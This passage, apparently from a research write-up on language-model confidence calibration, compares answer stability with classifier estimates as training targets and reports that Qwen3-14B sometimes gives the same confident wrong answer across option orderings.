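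Xi and colleagues avoided the near-constant targets that ruined Cacioli's planned experiment. They kept questions the model got wrong and sampled at a temperature of 1.5, which probably made the answers more varied. The classifier's estimates were still a better training target than answer stability, mainly because of the 13.4% of questions on which the estimates were much higher. On those questions, stability was on average 0.38 below the model's accuracy, and the model trained on stability reproduced the error.

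Stable errors remained a problem even with the better target. In a separate multiple-choice test by Xi and colleagues, Qwen3-14B sometimes gave the same wrong answer in all four orders of the options. Average confidence in those answers ranged from 0.65 to 0.89 across methods and was 0.67 for the classifier. Training on stability would probably not help, because a wrong answer that never changes has a target of 100.
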